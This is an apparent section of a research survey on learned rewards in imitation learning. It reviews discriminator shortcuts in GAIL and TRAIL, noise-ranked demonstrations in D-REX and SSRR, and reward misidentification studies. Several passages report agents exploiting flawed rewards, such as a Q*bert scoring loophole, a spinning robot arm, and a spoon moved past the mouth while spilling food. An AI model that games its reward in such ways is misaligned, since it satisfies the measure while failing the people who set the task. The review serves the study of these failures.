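None of these studies measured whether the learned reward ranks a clumsy success above a failure that looks human. Ibarz and colleagues came closest by comparing the learned reward with the real score, but only on the play of trained agents. A reward can track the score across one agent's play and still give a large bonus to anything that looks like the demonstrator. In Minecraft, nobody reported whether the reward model scored an agent's clip in which a log dropped higher than a demonstrator's clip in which none did.

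About 5 percent of the human demonstrations recorded for the 2022 BASALT contest ended because the player died or ran out of time. The demonstration-beats-agent rule would rank these failed recordings above every attempt by an agent, including successful ones.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published 3,049 comparisons in which people said which player had done better overall and, separately, which seemed more human-like. The agent of the contest's winning team, GoUp, was something like a clumsy success. It made waterfalls about as often as the human players but did poorly on all the other criteria for that task. Comparisons like those in *BEDD* could show whether a learned reward follows skill or human-likeness. Comparisons between two agents would be the most useful, because the human players came out ahead of every learning agent on every quality, so a reward for either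 skill or human-likeness would favour the humans.

### Later tests in simulated control

In simulated walking and running, comparisons between demonstrator and agent have worked well. Sikchi trained agents from a single demonstration, without access to the demonstrator's actions. The method ranked the demonstration above the agent's behaviour and placed artificial blends of the two in between. Across five simulated bodies, its two versions reached between 87 and 101 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand, the method struggled even after long training. It succeeded only when the team added ten other attempts, ranked by their true reward. Sikchi also reports that the learned rewards were not robust or reusable, even where the agents performed well.

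The most direct test of the rule comes from traffic simulation. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) first trained a model on recordings of real traffic to generate eight seconds of movement for up to 128 road users. They then tuned it further in two ways, using a method similar to DPO and the same number of comparisons each time. For one version, they followed the rule and ranked the real recording above anything the model generated. For the other, they ranked the model's own simulations by how close they were to the real recording in features such as collisions, distance from the road edge and speed.

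| Training | Realism score | Ranks the model's own simulations correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.721 | Not reported |
| Recording beats model | 0.720 | 52% |
| Model's own simulations compared | 0.739 | 84% |

The rule did not change realism. It also taught the model almost nothing about which of its own simulations were better, as it picked the better one about half the time, the same as guessing. Tian and Goel found that tuning mainly made the real recordings more probable, while the model's better and worse simulations stayed about as probable as before. They warn that when preferred and rejected examples come from different sources, training may emphasise the differences between the sources over what makes behaviour good.

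The 84 percent is less impressive than it looks, because "correctly" means in agreement with the distance measure that Tian and Goel used to create that version's labels. The realism score is a separate measure, though it uses many of the same features. The choice of features also mattered, since realism fell below its starting level when they measured distance by progress alone or by comfort alone. Comparing the model's own simulations meant that the labels no longer depended on the source of the driving, but someone still had to decide what counted as good driving.

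*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) applies a similar method to robot control. It also creates preferences without a human judge, but it scores each segment by its progress relative to the demonstrations, labels the higher-scoring segment in each pair as preferred, and discards pairs whose scores are too close.

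## How do imitation discriminators end up rewarding irrelevant details?

A discriminator ends up rewarding irrelevant details when those details identify the demonstrator more reliably than task performance does. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting layout in all 100 demonstrations, and the agent scored about 30 out of 200. When the researchers trained the discriminator to ignore the starting layout, the agent scored about 180. Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this account, though one suggests that an agent's own training settings can also keep it from improving.

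### Two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues ran the block-lifting experiment to test their argument that irrelevant details come to dominate the reward as an agent improves. They call their method TRAIL, after the title of their paper. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering a simulated arm with a hand controller. An agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, during which the task was complete. The team used this score only for evaluation and trained the agent with the reward −log(1 − D), where D was computed from a single frame.

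The table's baseline is GAIL with early stopping, which ends an episode soon after the agent starts to succeed. TRAIL also makes the discriminator unlearn details that are visible before the task begins. "Image changes" means random changes to the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the frames during training. The scores are approximate, and each is the best average from the first 12 hours.

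| Task | Image changes | Baseline | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block alone | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Red block alone | No | 115 | 165 |
| Two other blocks nearby | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Two other blocks nearby | No | 5 | 10 |

When the red block was the only block and image changes were on, the baseline did slightly better than TRAIL, so it was not simply a weak learner. The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, and behavioural cloning, which uses no discriminator, did about as well with them as without them.

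Two further tests point to the memorised layouts as the cause. In one, the team started the agent's training episodes from layouts that occurred in the demonstrations, so the layout no longer identified the source. The baseline then did much better, even though the final evaluation still used fresh layouts. In the other, they recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The baseline discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, classing the new ones as agent behaviour. A person doing the task properly in an unfamiliar layout therefore received a low reward. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets similarly.

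The held-out test is especially useful because it examines the reward directly. An agent can fail for many reasons, but a reward that gives lower scores to new recordings of human operators doing the same task has learned something other than the task.

The team also added a cue that the agent could not change by making the gripper a different shade in the demonstrations than in the agent's episodes. This imitated the scratches and wear that a real robot picks up after the demonstrations are recorded. The baseline got worse at lifting, despite the random changes to brightness and contrast, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators. When the team combined this change with the extra blocks, GAIL made no progress. TRAIL took longer than before but still overtook behavioural cloning.

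Ordinary GAIL also failed at stacking blocks and at inserting one block into another, even though these tasks had no planted cue. TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on both. An agent that received the true score as its reward succeeded only at simple lifting, probably because it rarely completed the harder tasks by chance. A discriminator gives some reward at every step, which is valuable when that reward depends on features relevant to the task.

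### How success makes the reward worse

Once the agent can lift the block too, refitting lowers the reward for lifting, as the density ratio implies. The agent's performance can then get worse again.

Early stopping is meant to prevent this by keeping success rare in the agent's data. Żołna and colleagues restarted an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row.

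In an invented example, half of all demonstration frames show a lifted block. The agent lifts its block at step 60 of 200 and holds it until the end, so 70 percent of its frames show a lifted block. The best discriminator then gives a lifted block a logit 0.85 lower than a block on the table, which punishes the agent for holding the block. If the episode instead ends ten steps after the lift, only 10 of the agent's 70 frames show a lifted block, and its logit is 1.79 higher than that of a block on the table.

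Early stopping makes the labelling rule more accurate because, when nearly all the agent's frames show unfinished attempts, "demonstration beats agent" comes closer to meaning "success beats failure".

The team compared three ways of choosing when to stop, on lifting, stacking and putting a block in a box. Stopping based on the true score worked best, which supports the idea that the agent's own successes were part of the problem. That option is unrealistic because anyone who has the true score has little need for a discriminator. Stopping based on the discriminator's score reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit of 50 steps did not work for every task, and results were very sensitive to the limit.

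Early stopping did not fix the baseline when there were extra blocks. The discriminator can use the layout in the first frame to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's episodes, before the agent has succeeded at anything.

### A reward that knows only the source

Żołna and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn from the source label alone by replacing the discriminator with an oracle that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. This is the worst case for a discriminator, where it separates the sources perfectly and its output contains no other information. On simple lifting, agents trained with the oracle scored about half as much as TRAIL. With the extra blocks, they averaged less than 5.

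The oracle gives the same rewards as SQIL, the method that slightly outperformed a learned reward in Minecraft. This constant reward works only if the agent can return to situations from the demonstrations, which the fixed trees in Minecraft made easy. In the lifting task, the blocks were arranged differently each time, and two extra blocks made a close match with any demonstration even less likely. This probably explains why the constant reward was competitive in Minecraft and nearly useless in the lifting task, although the studies also used different learning algorithms.

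The comparison also shows that the baseline's discriminator had learned something about lifting. On simple lifting, where the discriminator had little else to exploit, the baseline scored about as well as TRAIL and roughly twice as well as the oracle.

### Unlearning the opening frames

TRAIL's main addition is a pair of constraining sets, one of demonstration frames and one of agent frames, chosen to differ only in irrelevant details. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of every episode, which cover half a second on one of their two robot arms and a full second on the other. This is too early for the demonstrator or the agent to have made progress on the task. If the discriminator can still distinguish demonstrations from agent episodes from these frames, it must be using the layout, the gripper's colour or another detail unrelated to lifting.

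Write G(demo, agent) for the GAIL objective given earlier, which the discriminator tries to make as large as possible. TRAIL subtracts the same quantity for the constraining sets:

$$G(\text{demo}, \text{agent}) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \, G(\text{early demo}, \text{early agent})$$

The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. Training then improves the discriminator on ordinary frames and makes it worse on early ones. Otherwise the bracket equals 0, which removes the second term. If the term stayed, training could make the discriminator confidently misclassify the early frames, which would still require using the same cue.

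Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames made little difference. Beyond 20, results gradually got worse, presumably because later frames start to show the task itself, and the discriminator learns to ignore that too. The team also tried constraining sets made from random movements, recorded in both the demonstrator's and the agent's settings. These worked about as well, but recording them requires going back to the demonstrator's setting, whereas early frames are already in the data.

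With this method, the designer doesn't have to list every irrelevant detail, but still has to know which part of the data contains no information about the task. This is easy for a block-lifting episode but would be harder for a written answer, whose opening words may already contain part of the solution.

The constraining sets also miss any cue that appears only once the work begins. A person may pause before closing the gripper, or approach the block in a curve. Neither habit shows in the first half second or in random movements, so the constraint doesn't keep the discriminator from using it. TRAIL's experiments therefore show how to reduce reliance on cues in the scene, such as colours and layouts, but not whether the same method would work for a demonstrator's manner of moving. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that constraining sets may be difficult or impossible to build when the differences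 between the sources change over time, but add that sets covering only some irrelevant details should still help.

### Why ordinary regularisation falls short

Żołna and colleagues argue that regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, cannot be enough to fix a discriminator that memorises 100 layouts. A useful discriminator has to detect the red block's position in the image, and a general penalty on complexity doesn't distinguish that position from the blue block's. Irrelevant features are also often easier to learn than the task. For example, a strongly regularised discriminator could learn only the shade of a gripper, and not whether its fingers have closed around a block.

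The tests mostly support this. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. A method that trains the discriminator's internal features to be the same for both sources did not solve the problem either.

General measures still helped. In one variant, the team left the image-processing layers at their random starting values and trained only a tiny network on top. Combined with early stopping, this variant beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, though it remained clearly below TRAIL. TRAIL also depended on the random image changes. Without them, its score on that task fell from 180 to 10. The constraining sets and the general measures seem to address different parts of the problem.

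Another option is to remove the irrelevant information before it reaches the discriminator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) does this for videos in which the demonstrator's lighting, colours or textures differ from the agent's. The method compares each frame with the previous one and records only whether each pixel became clearly brighter, clearly darker or neither. This record depends on the ratio between the pixel's brightness in the two frames, which stays the same if the light doubles in both. The method also shifts one frame by a pixel so that the outlines of motionless objects don't vanish.

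Removing colour also relies on knowing in advance what is irrelevant. It would probably have removed much of the difference in gripper shade. But a discriminator could still have memorised the outlines of the extra blocks, and the arm would have had more trouble finding the red block.

### Human and machine demonstrators

Many imitation studies use a trained agent as the demonstrator because it can supply any number of recordings. This may hide the problem, since a trained agent and a learning agent in the same simulator share most of their habits. Orsini and colleagues compared human and trained-agent demonstrators on their door-opening and hammering tasks. They report scores relative to each demonstrator, so the table converts the scores back to the task's own reward to make them comparable. The team chose each agent's training settings at random, after excluding the clearly poor options.

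| Task and demonstrator | Demonstrator's score | Score that 5% of agents exceeded | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, human | 796 | about 650 | about 3,100 |
| Door, trained agent | 2,882 | about 2,600 | about 3,350 |
| Hammer, human | 3,071 | about 3,600 | about 18,300 |
| Hammer, trained agent | 12,794 | about 16,200 | about 18,700 |

The best agents did almost equally well with human and machine demonstrations. But an agent that was merely among the top 5 percent scored about four times as high with a machine demonstrator as with a human one. Agents could therefore still do well with human recordings, but this depended much more on finding the right settings. The best scores come from single runs among thousands, so luck probably helped.

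The best agents trained on human recordings also far outscored the people they imitated, partly because those people were not aiming for exactly what the task's reward measures. The demonstrators sometimes stopped before the door was fully open, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations failed altogether.

Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the situations usually helped when the demonstrations came from machines, but leaving the actions out worked better when they came from people. The team suspects that the fixed length of the agent's episodes forced it to make similar movements at a different speed from the person. The discriminator could then use speed to tell the two apart, and hiding the actions would hide part of that difference. People also pause to think, so in some situations doing nothing is the most common action and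 the useful action is rare.

Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was among the best regularisers on every task except the two with human data. On those two, a loss that treats the agent's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad, instead of labelling all of it bad, did better. This fits the idea that the blanket label is part of the problem, but they measured only the agents' performance, not which features their discriminators used.

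### Newer robot studies

*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, late 2026) did examine those features, in walking robots trained on recorded human movement. Fitting the recordings to the robot's body can leave its feet sliding over the ground or sinking into it. A simulated robot cannot reproduce these faults, so a discriminator can use them to identify the demonstrations. The team therefore trains a second agent to follow the recording in the simulator and uses that agent's movements as the demonstrations.

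The most informative experiment kept this demonstrator fixed on a single running motion and varied only the amount of random noise in its actions. The learning agent's noise stayed at 0.05. When the demonstrator had no noise, the discriminator relied heavily on a few input features and easily told the demonstrator from the agent. When both had noise of 0.05, it relied on the features much more evenly, and its loss rose to about 0.69, the same as guessing. A difference unrelated to how to run was therefore enough to change which features the discriminator relied on.

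However, the agent followed the recording most accurately when the demonstrator's noise was 0.03, which was not the level that made the sources hardest to tell apart. More noise also made the demonstrator worse at running, and at 0.1 it failed every time. The full method produced the smallest gap between the discriminator's scores for the two sources on all 12 motions, but it followed the recording more accurately than the standard method on only seven. The gains were largest for cartwheels and kicks. Replacing the fitted recordings made less difference for running and walking, where they were already within the robot's abilities.

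Some human movements are useful to a person but impossible for a robot. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) recorded people reaching for and picking up an object, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts that a four-legged robot would struggle to copy. With ordinary adversarial imitation, the real robot picked up the object in 10 to 20 percent of trials. When the team gave less weight to demonstrated movements that looked unlike what the robot had done so far, success rose to 70 to 80 percent. They ran only ten trials per condition, but simulation showed a similar gap.

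Their method handles cues that constraining sets would miss because they appear in the middle of the task, such as an impossible reach. Nobody has to mark which frames are irrelevant, since the weights come from the robot's own experience. The study shows that impossible movements harm learning, but it doesn't establish how the discriminator used them.

A discriminator can also learn the right feature and still be of little use. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) studied a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg to hit a ball. They took recorded situations, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored each version with a GAIL discriminator. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, which makes sense for this game. But the discriminator's estimated probability that a situation came from a demonstration ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the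 agent played badly.

The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent almost always used its maximum of 1.0, so the discriminator could have separated the two by speed alone. Sohm and colleagues therefore warn against treating the weak response to distance as the cause of the bad play. The discriminator was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, which suggests it made little use of speed. However, the team had paused the discriminator's training whenever it became too accurate on the agent's behaviour.

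Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, give a reason to be cautious about all such diagnoses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to put objects on a plate, using recordings of a stronger model. Their first discriminator saw both the robot's state and its actions. It reached 99.8 percent accuracy within a few steps, while the agent's success rate fell from 26.2 to 25.4 percent. Although this looks just like the failure in the block-lifting study, neither weakening the discriminator to between 70 and 80 percent accuracy nor restricting its input to the robot's joint positions helped.

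Success rose to 68.8 percent only when the agent's learning rate was 25 times higher, with the same joint-position discriminator. More updates per batch of practice later raised it to 76.6 percent. At the original learning rate, even a method that used the stronger model's probabilities for each action had reached only 28.1 percent. Much of the early failure may therefore have occurred because the agent learned too slowly to benefit from any reward. Zhu and Wang did not try the 99.8 percent discriminator at the higher rate, so its reward may have been poor as well.

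Their final reward also does not depend on whether the object is on the plate, because it is computed only from the robot's joint positions. In one evaluation episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The best agent had the object in place at some point in 76.6 percent of episodes, but at the end in only 58.6 percent. The stronger model that served as its demonstrator showed a similar drop, from 93.8 to 77.3 percent, so the agent may have learned this from the demonstrations.

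## Does ranking behaviour from a single source solve the problem?

Ranking behaviour from a single source solves only part of the problem. When both sides of every pair come from the same source, a reward model can't pick the preferred one by identifying who produced it, so details such as a gripper's colour no longer help. But without a judge, the ranking has to come from a rule, such as "less random noise is better" or "later is better", and the reward can then track whatever correlates with that rule. Even correct labels don't guarantee a good reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 correctly labelled pairs, all generated from a single expert agent for each task. The models correctly predicted 93 to 98 percent of new comparisons, but agents trained with these rewards failed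 at least 90 percent of the time on two of the three main tasks.

### Learning from a ranked list

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of behaviour. Most versions look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem close to perfect, so an agent trained on it rarely does much better than the demonstrator. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others. If a feature increases from the worst attempt to the best, an agent may be able to increase it further.

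T-REX starts with attempts ranked from worst to best. It draws two attempts, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and marks the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as preferred. It fits a reward to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then freezes the reward and trains an agent on it. Twelve attempts make only 66 pairs, but cutting clips let the team draw 6,000 pairs from them. Some of the labels are wrong because a good attempt can contain a stretch of poor play.

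In the Atari experiments, the 12 demonstrations came from successive stages of one agent's training and were ranked by true score. The new agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, scoring 221 points against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro, but they scored zero in Hero.

T-REX assumes that the ranking is roughly right, and that whatever separates bad attempts from mediocre ones also separates mediocre ones from good ones. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance held up until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Extrapolating from the ranked attempts to better ones is less reliable. On Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run forward, the best attempt in the larger set covered a distance of 55, but the T-REX agent covered only 7.

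Someone still has to rank the behaviour. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking it automatically, by placing attempts from later in an agent's training above earlier ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this worked about as well as the true ranking. Shaikh and colleagues later applied the same rule to successive versions of a language model. But the rule requires recordings of a learner as it improves, which an ordinary set of demonstrations doesn't provide.

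### Making a ranking with noise

A follow-up method, D-REX, creates the ranking by degrading the demonstrator's behaviour. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, then let it play with random actions mixed in. At a noise level of 0.25, for instance, it picks a random action a quarter of the time. In Atari, they recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels from 0.02 to 1. Every game with less noise ranks above every game with more, and T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking.

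The method assumes that the clone plays clearly better than chance and that more noise makes it play worse. The second assumption held fairly well on the nine tasks the team checked, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may fail in more complex domains.

D-REX agents beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. For the seven Atari games, the table compares D-REX with GAIL and with an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did.

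| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

The last column, for the constant reward, is a useful check because D-REX keeps its learned reward positive, and an always-positive reward encourages an agent to stay alive. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, staying alive was enough to beat the best demonstration, so beating it is weak evidence that the reward captures the demonstrator's intentions. D-REX did score higher than the constant reward in those games, although in Q*bert it also exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence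 because an agent can survive indefinitely in both by doing nothing. Agents trained on the constant reward learned nothing in these two games, while those trained with D-REX learned to play.

### What noise removes and what it leaves

The density-ratio argument shows which cues D-REX eliminates. With just two noise levels, a label depends only on which level produced the clip, so the earlier formula applies with the levels in place of the demonstrator and the agent:

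$$r(x) = \log\frac{p_{less\ noise}(x)}{p_{more\ noise}(x)} + c$$

A feature that is equally common at both levels has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the reward. This excludes the colour of the gripper, the lighting and the camera angle, because the same clone produced every clip in the same setting. These are the cues that caused the discriminators to fail in the block-lifting study. Brown and colleagues similarly describe noise as a way of selecting features.

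Ranking one source's behaviour by how much noise was added to it introduces another confound, jitter. Random actions make a robot shake, so its movement tends to be smoother when less noise is added. A reward for smoothness could predict the ranking well without measuring the task at all, and it would give a high score to a robot that stands still.

The demonstrator's habits can survive too, because the clone copies them and noise then breaks them up. Imagine a demonstrator who always taps the table before lifting a block. The clone taps in 90 percent of clips without noise and in 30 percent with it, and lifts the block in 60 percent without noise and 20 percent with it. If the two are independent, a tap raises the reward by

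$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 3.0$$

and a lift by

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 1.8$$

The pointless tap earns more reward than the lift. With other numbers the lift would earn more, and there is some reason to expect this to happen often, since random actions tend to ruin precise, difficult steps first. But the method rewards any behaviour that noise destroys, whether or not it is part of the task.

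The Seaquest reward, at least, captured something about the game. It fell sharply when the player's submarine was about to hit an enemy, which has little to do with jitter.

### Fitting a curve to the noise

D-REX records which of two attempts had more noise but not how much more. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this matters. Take three attempts in order of increasing noise, with total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. One pair pushes r₂ down, below r₁, and another pushes it up, above r₃. The loss is smallest when the two gaps are equal:

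$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

This result doesn't depend on the noise levels, so an attempt that falls between a clean one and a completely random one gets the same reward whether it has 1 percent noise or 50 percent.

Across five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve rather than in equal steps. The curve's steepness and position vary from task to task. The curve accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 81 percent under D-REX's assumption.

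Their method, SSRR, uses the curve in three steps:

1. Train an agent and an initial reward by adversarial imitation, add different amounts of noise to the agent's actions, and score the resulting attempts with the initial reward.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to those scores, which gives an expected score for each noise level.
3. Train a new reward so that its total for each attempt matches the curve at that attempt's noise level.

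The initial reward comes from a discriminator, so the difference between demonstrator and agent can still affect the final reward. Its effect on the labels is limited, because the initial reward shapes them only through a curve described by four numbers. A discriminator that relied on style could make the curve too steep or too flat, but it couldn't directly pass on which clips look human. Style is more likely to affect the final reward through the agent's behaviour. If the agent has learned a mannerism from adversarial imitation, noise will disrupt it, and the new reward may then reward the mannerism.

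The next table shows each learned reward's correlation with the true reward, where 1 is perfect, and how well agents trained on the learned rewards performed.

| Robot | Correlation, D-REX | Correlation, SSRR | Best demonstration | D-REX agent | SSRR agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

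The curve explains only part of this. SSRR's noisy attempts came from an adversarially trained agent, and the team had also added noise during that training. When D-REX used the same attempts, its correlation on Hopper rose from −0.02 to 0.88, though on Ant it fell to 0.20. The agents' scores also overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the team trained each agent on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true reward, which isn't available to someone who needs to learn a reward.

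Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a table tennis topspin stroke from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75 percent of strokes, compared with 20 percent for ordinary adversarial imitation, and its successful returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrations.

### Adding the source label back

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) combine the noise ranking with the rule that demonstration beats agent. To avoid running a noisy robot in the real world, they run the clone in a learned simulator, a network that predicts what happens after each action. They rank the clone's attempts by noise, comparing only those that start in the same situation, and rank every demonstration above every attempt by the clone.

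The added pairs restore the source cue, possibly in a stronger form. The demonstrations are recordings of the real environment, while the clone's attempts are a network's predictions, so any systematic prediction error could identify the source. The pairs that compare a demonstration with the noise-free clone also give little information about quality. In the D-REX experiments, a clone with little noise performed about as well as the average demonstration. If that holds here too, the two sides differ mostly in who produced them.

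Liu and colleagues use these labels only to train an initial reward, which they then refine with human comparisons. Those comparisons can correct a preference for style, provided they include some clumsy attempts that succeed and some stylish ones that fail.

### Elapsed time and progress

Time can also become a cue. When T-REX paired clips from two Atari games, the clip from the better game started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than pairing clips at random, probably because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. But it also means that anything else that changes as a game goes on helps predict the label. The team blacked out the score, the number of lives and displays such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest so that the reward model couldn't use them. The problem still appeared in Pong, where the learned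 reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly, and the agent lost by two points on average.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* measures progress directly. It treats each frame of a demonstration as a small goal and uses image similarity to estimate how far a robot has got through those goals in order. Because this estimate hardly ever falls during an attempt, adding it up over a segment would favour late segments, even ones in which the robot does nothing. The method instead subtracts the progress at the start of the segment from the progress at its end. Using the difference rather than the sum raised the success rate from 32 to 97 percent for lifting a cube, and from 41 to 56 percent for hanging up a tool, the hardest of the five tasks.

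The pairs mix demonstrations with the robot's own attempts. Either can win in principle, but the comparison favours the demonstrations because it measures progress by similarity to a demonstration. The published algorithm also scores the reference demonstrations against themselves, which gives them a perfect match.

Leaving the demonstrations out of the pairs gave worse results, however. When the robot's behaviour was compared only with itself, with progress still measured against demonstrations, success at lifting fell from a starting level of 44 percent to 33 percent. It rose from 43 to 65 percent on moving a can and from 39 to 51 percent on fitting a nut over a peg. With 120 demonstrations included, the three tasks reached 97, 89 and 72 percent. A robot that fails most of the time produces few good segments to use as winners, so training only on its own behaviour lowers success.

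In a further test on a large pretrained robot model, with ten household-style tasks and five demonstrations of each, the method raised average success from 50.5 to 72.1 percent. Copying both the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts reached 64.8 percent, even though that approach used the simulator to identify the successes. For these tests, the two segments in each pair had to begin at about the same level of progress, which should weaken the time cue further. The method still assumes that a robot moves more or less steadily towards its goal, so it can penalise a useful step back, such as putting one object aside to reach another.

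### Correct labels and a wrong reward

Tien and colleagues removed both the source cue and the labelling errors of an automatic rule. For each task, they trained an expert agent on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts with six levels of noise, from none to completely random. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of attempts. They then trained new agents on the reward learned from these pairs and on the true reward.

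In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

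This is reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. On every task, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so poor training of the agents doesn't explain the result.

The robot in Feeding moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction, so it kept giving higher rewards after the spoon passed the mouth, even though the distance was growing again. The held-out attempts also came from the front, so they couldn't expose the mistake.

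In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm in the recorded attempts, where speeds were moderate. A spinning arm moves so much faster that even a small weight on speed outweighed everything else. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm that wasn't spinning below one that touched the target.

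The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. More data, a larger reward model and fewer irrelevant inputs did not fix this. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The reward model already had the positions and forces needed to calculate this, but apparently never combined them correctly.

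### Distractors, noisy judges and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then tried removing distractors from the reward model's input. In Reacher, the distractors are joint angles and speeds, which the true reward ignores. The more of them the researchers removed, the better the agent did. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the problem there came from a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Removing style features can therefore help, but it may not be enough.

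Even rare labelling errors hurt the agents' performance. One simulated judge chose at random between attempts of similar quality and more reliably when the attempts were far apart in quality. In one set of experiments, this judge mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of pairs, yet the agents did much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5 percent.

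T-REX, by contrast, still worked on Hopper when about 15 percent of the pairs were ranked wrongly. The tasks probably explain the difference. When Tien and colleagues tried HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, the learned reward scored the good agent above the bad one. They note that HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Many of the results for ranking methods come from running robots like this one, which may make reward learning look easier than it is.

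Hiding information from the reward model hurt performance most. When the model's input left out the food's position, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, against 97 percent when the input included the food's position. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without that information, so the task was still possible. This matters for any reward model that receives less information than a judge does, such as one that receives only small greyscale frames of a game.

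Two possible remedies failed. Penalising the agent for leaving the range of the training data made performance worse, because the penalty came from a discriminator that the agent could also exploit. In a preliminary test, the researchers collected correctly labelled attempts from the latest agent and updated the reward, repeating this 50 times, but the agents still did badly. Ibarz and colleagues had more success with continual labelling in Atari, so this result doesn't rule out the approach.

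### Two separate faults

Tien and colleagues show that a learned reward can be wrong even when every label is correct and refers to the task. More varied data can, at least in principle, fix this. If enough attempts put the spoon behind the head, correct labels will rank them lower, and a reward based on position alone will no longer fit the labels. Demonstration-beats-agent labels have the same weakness, and a second one that more data doesn't fix, because the density ratio rewards the demonstrator's habits however many pairs there are.

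The faults don't always simply add together, because fresh source labels would also penalise a spoon behind the head. The study can't show how much harm source labels would have added, because the researchers used the true reward for every pair.

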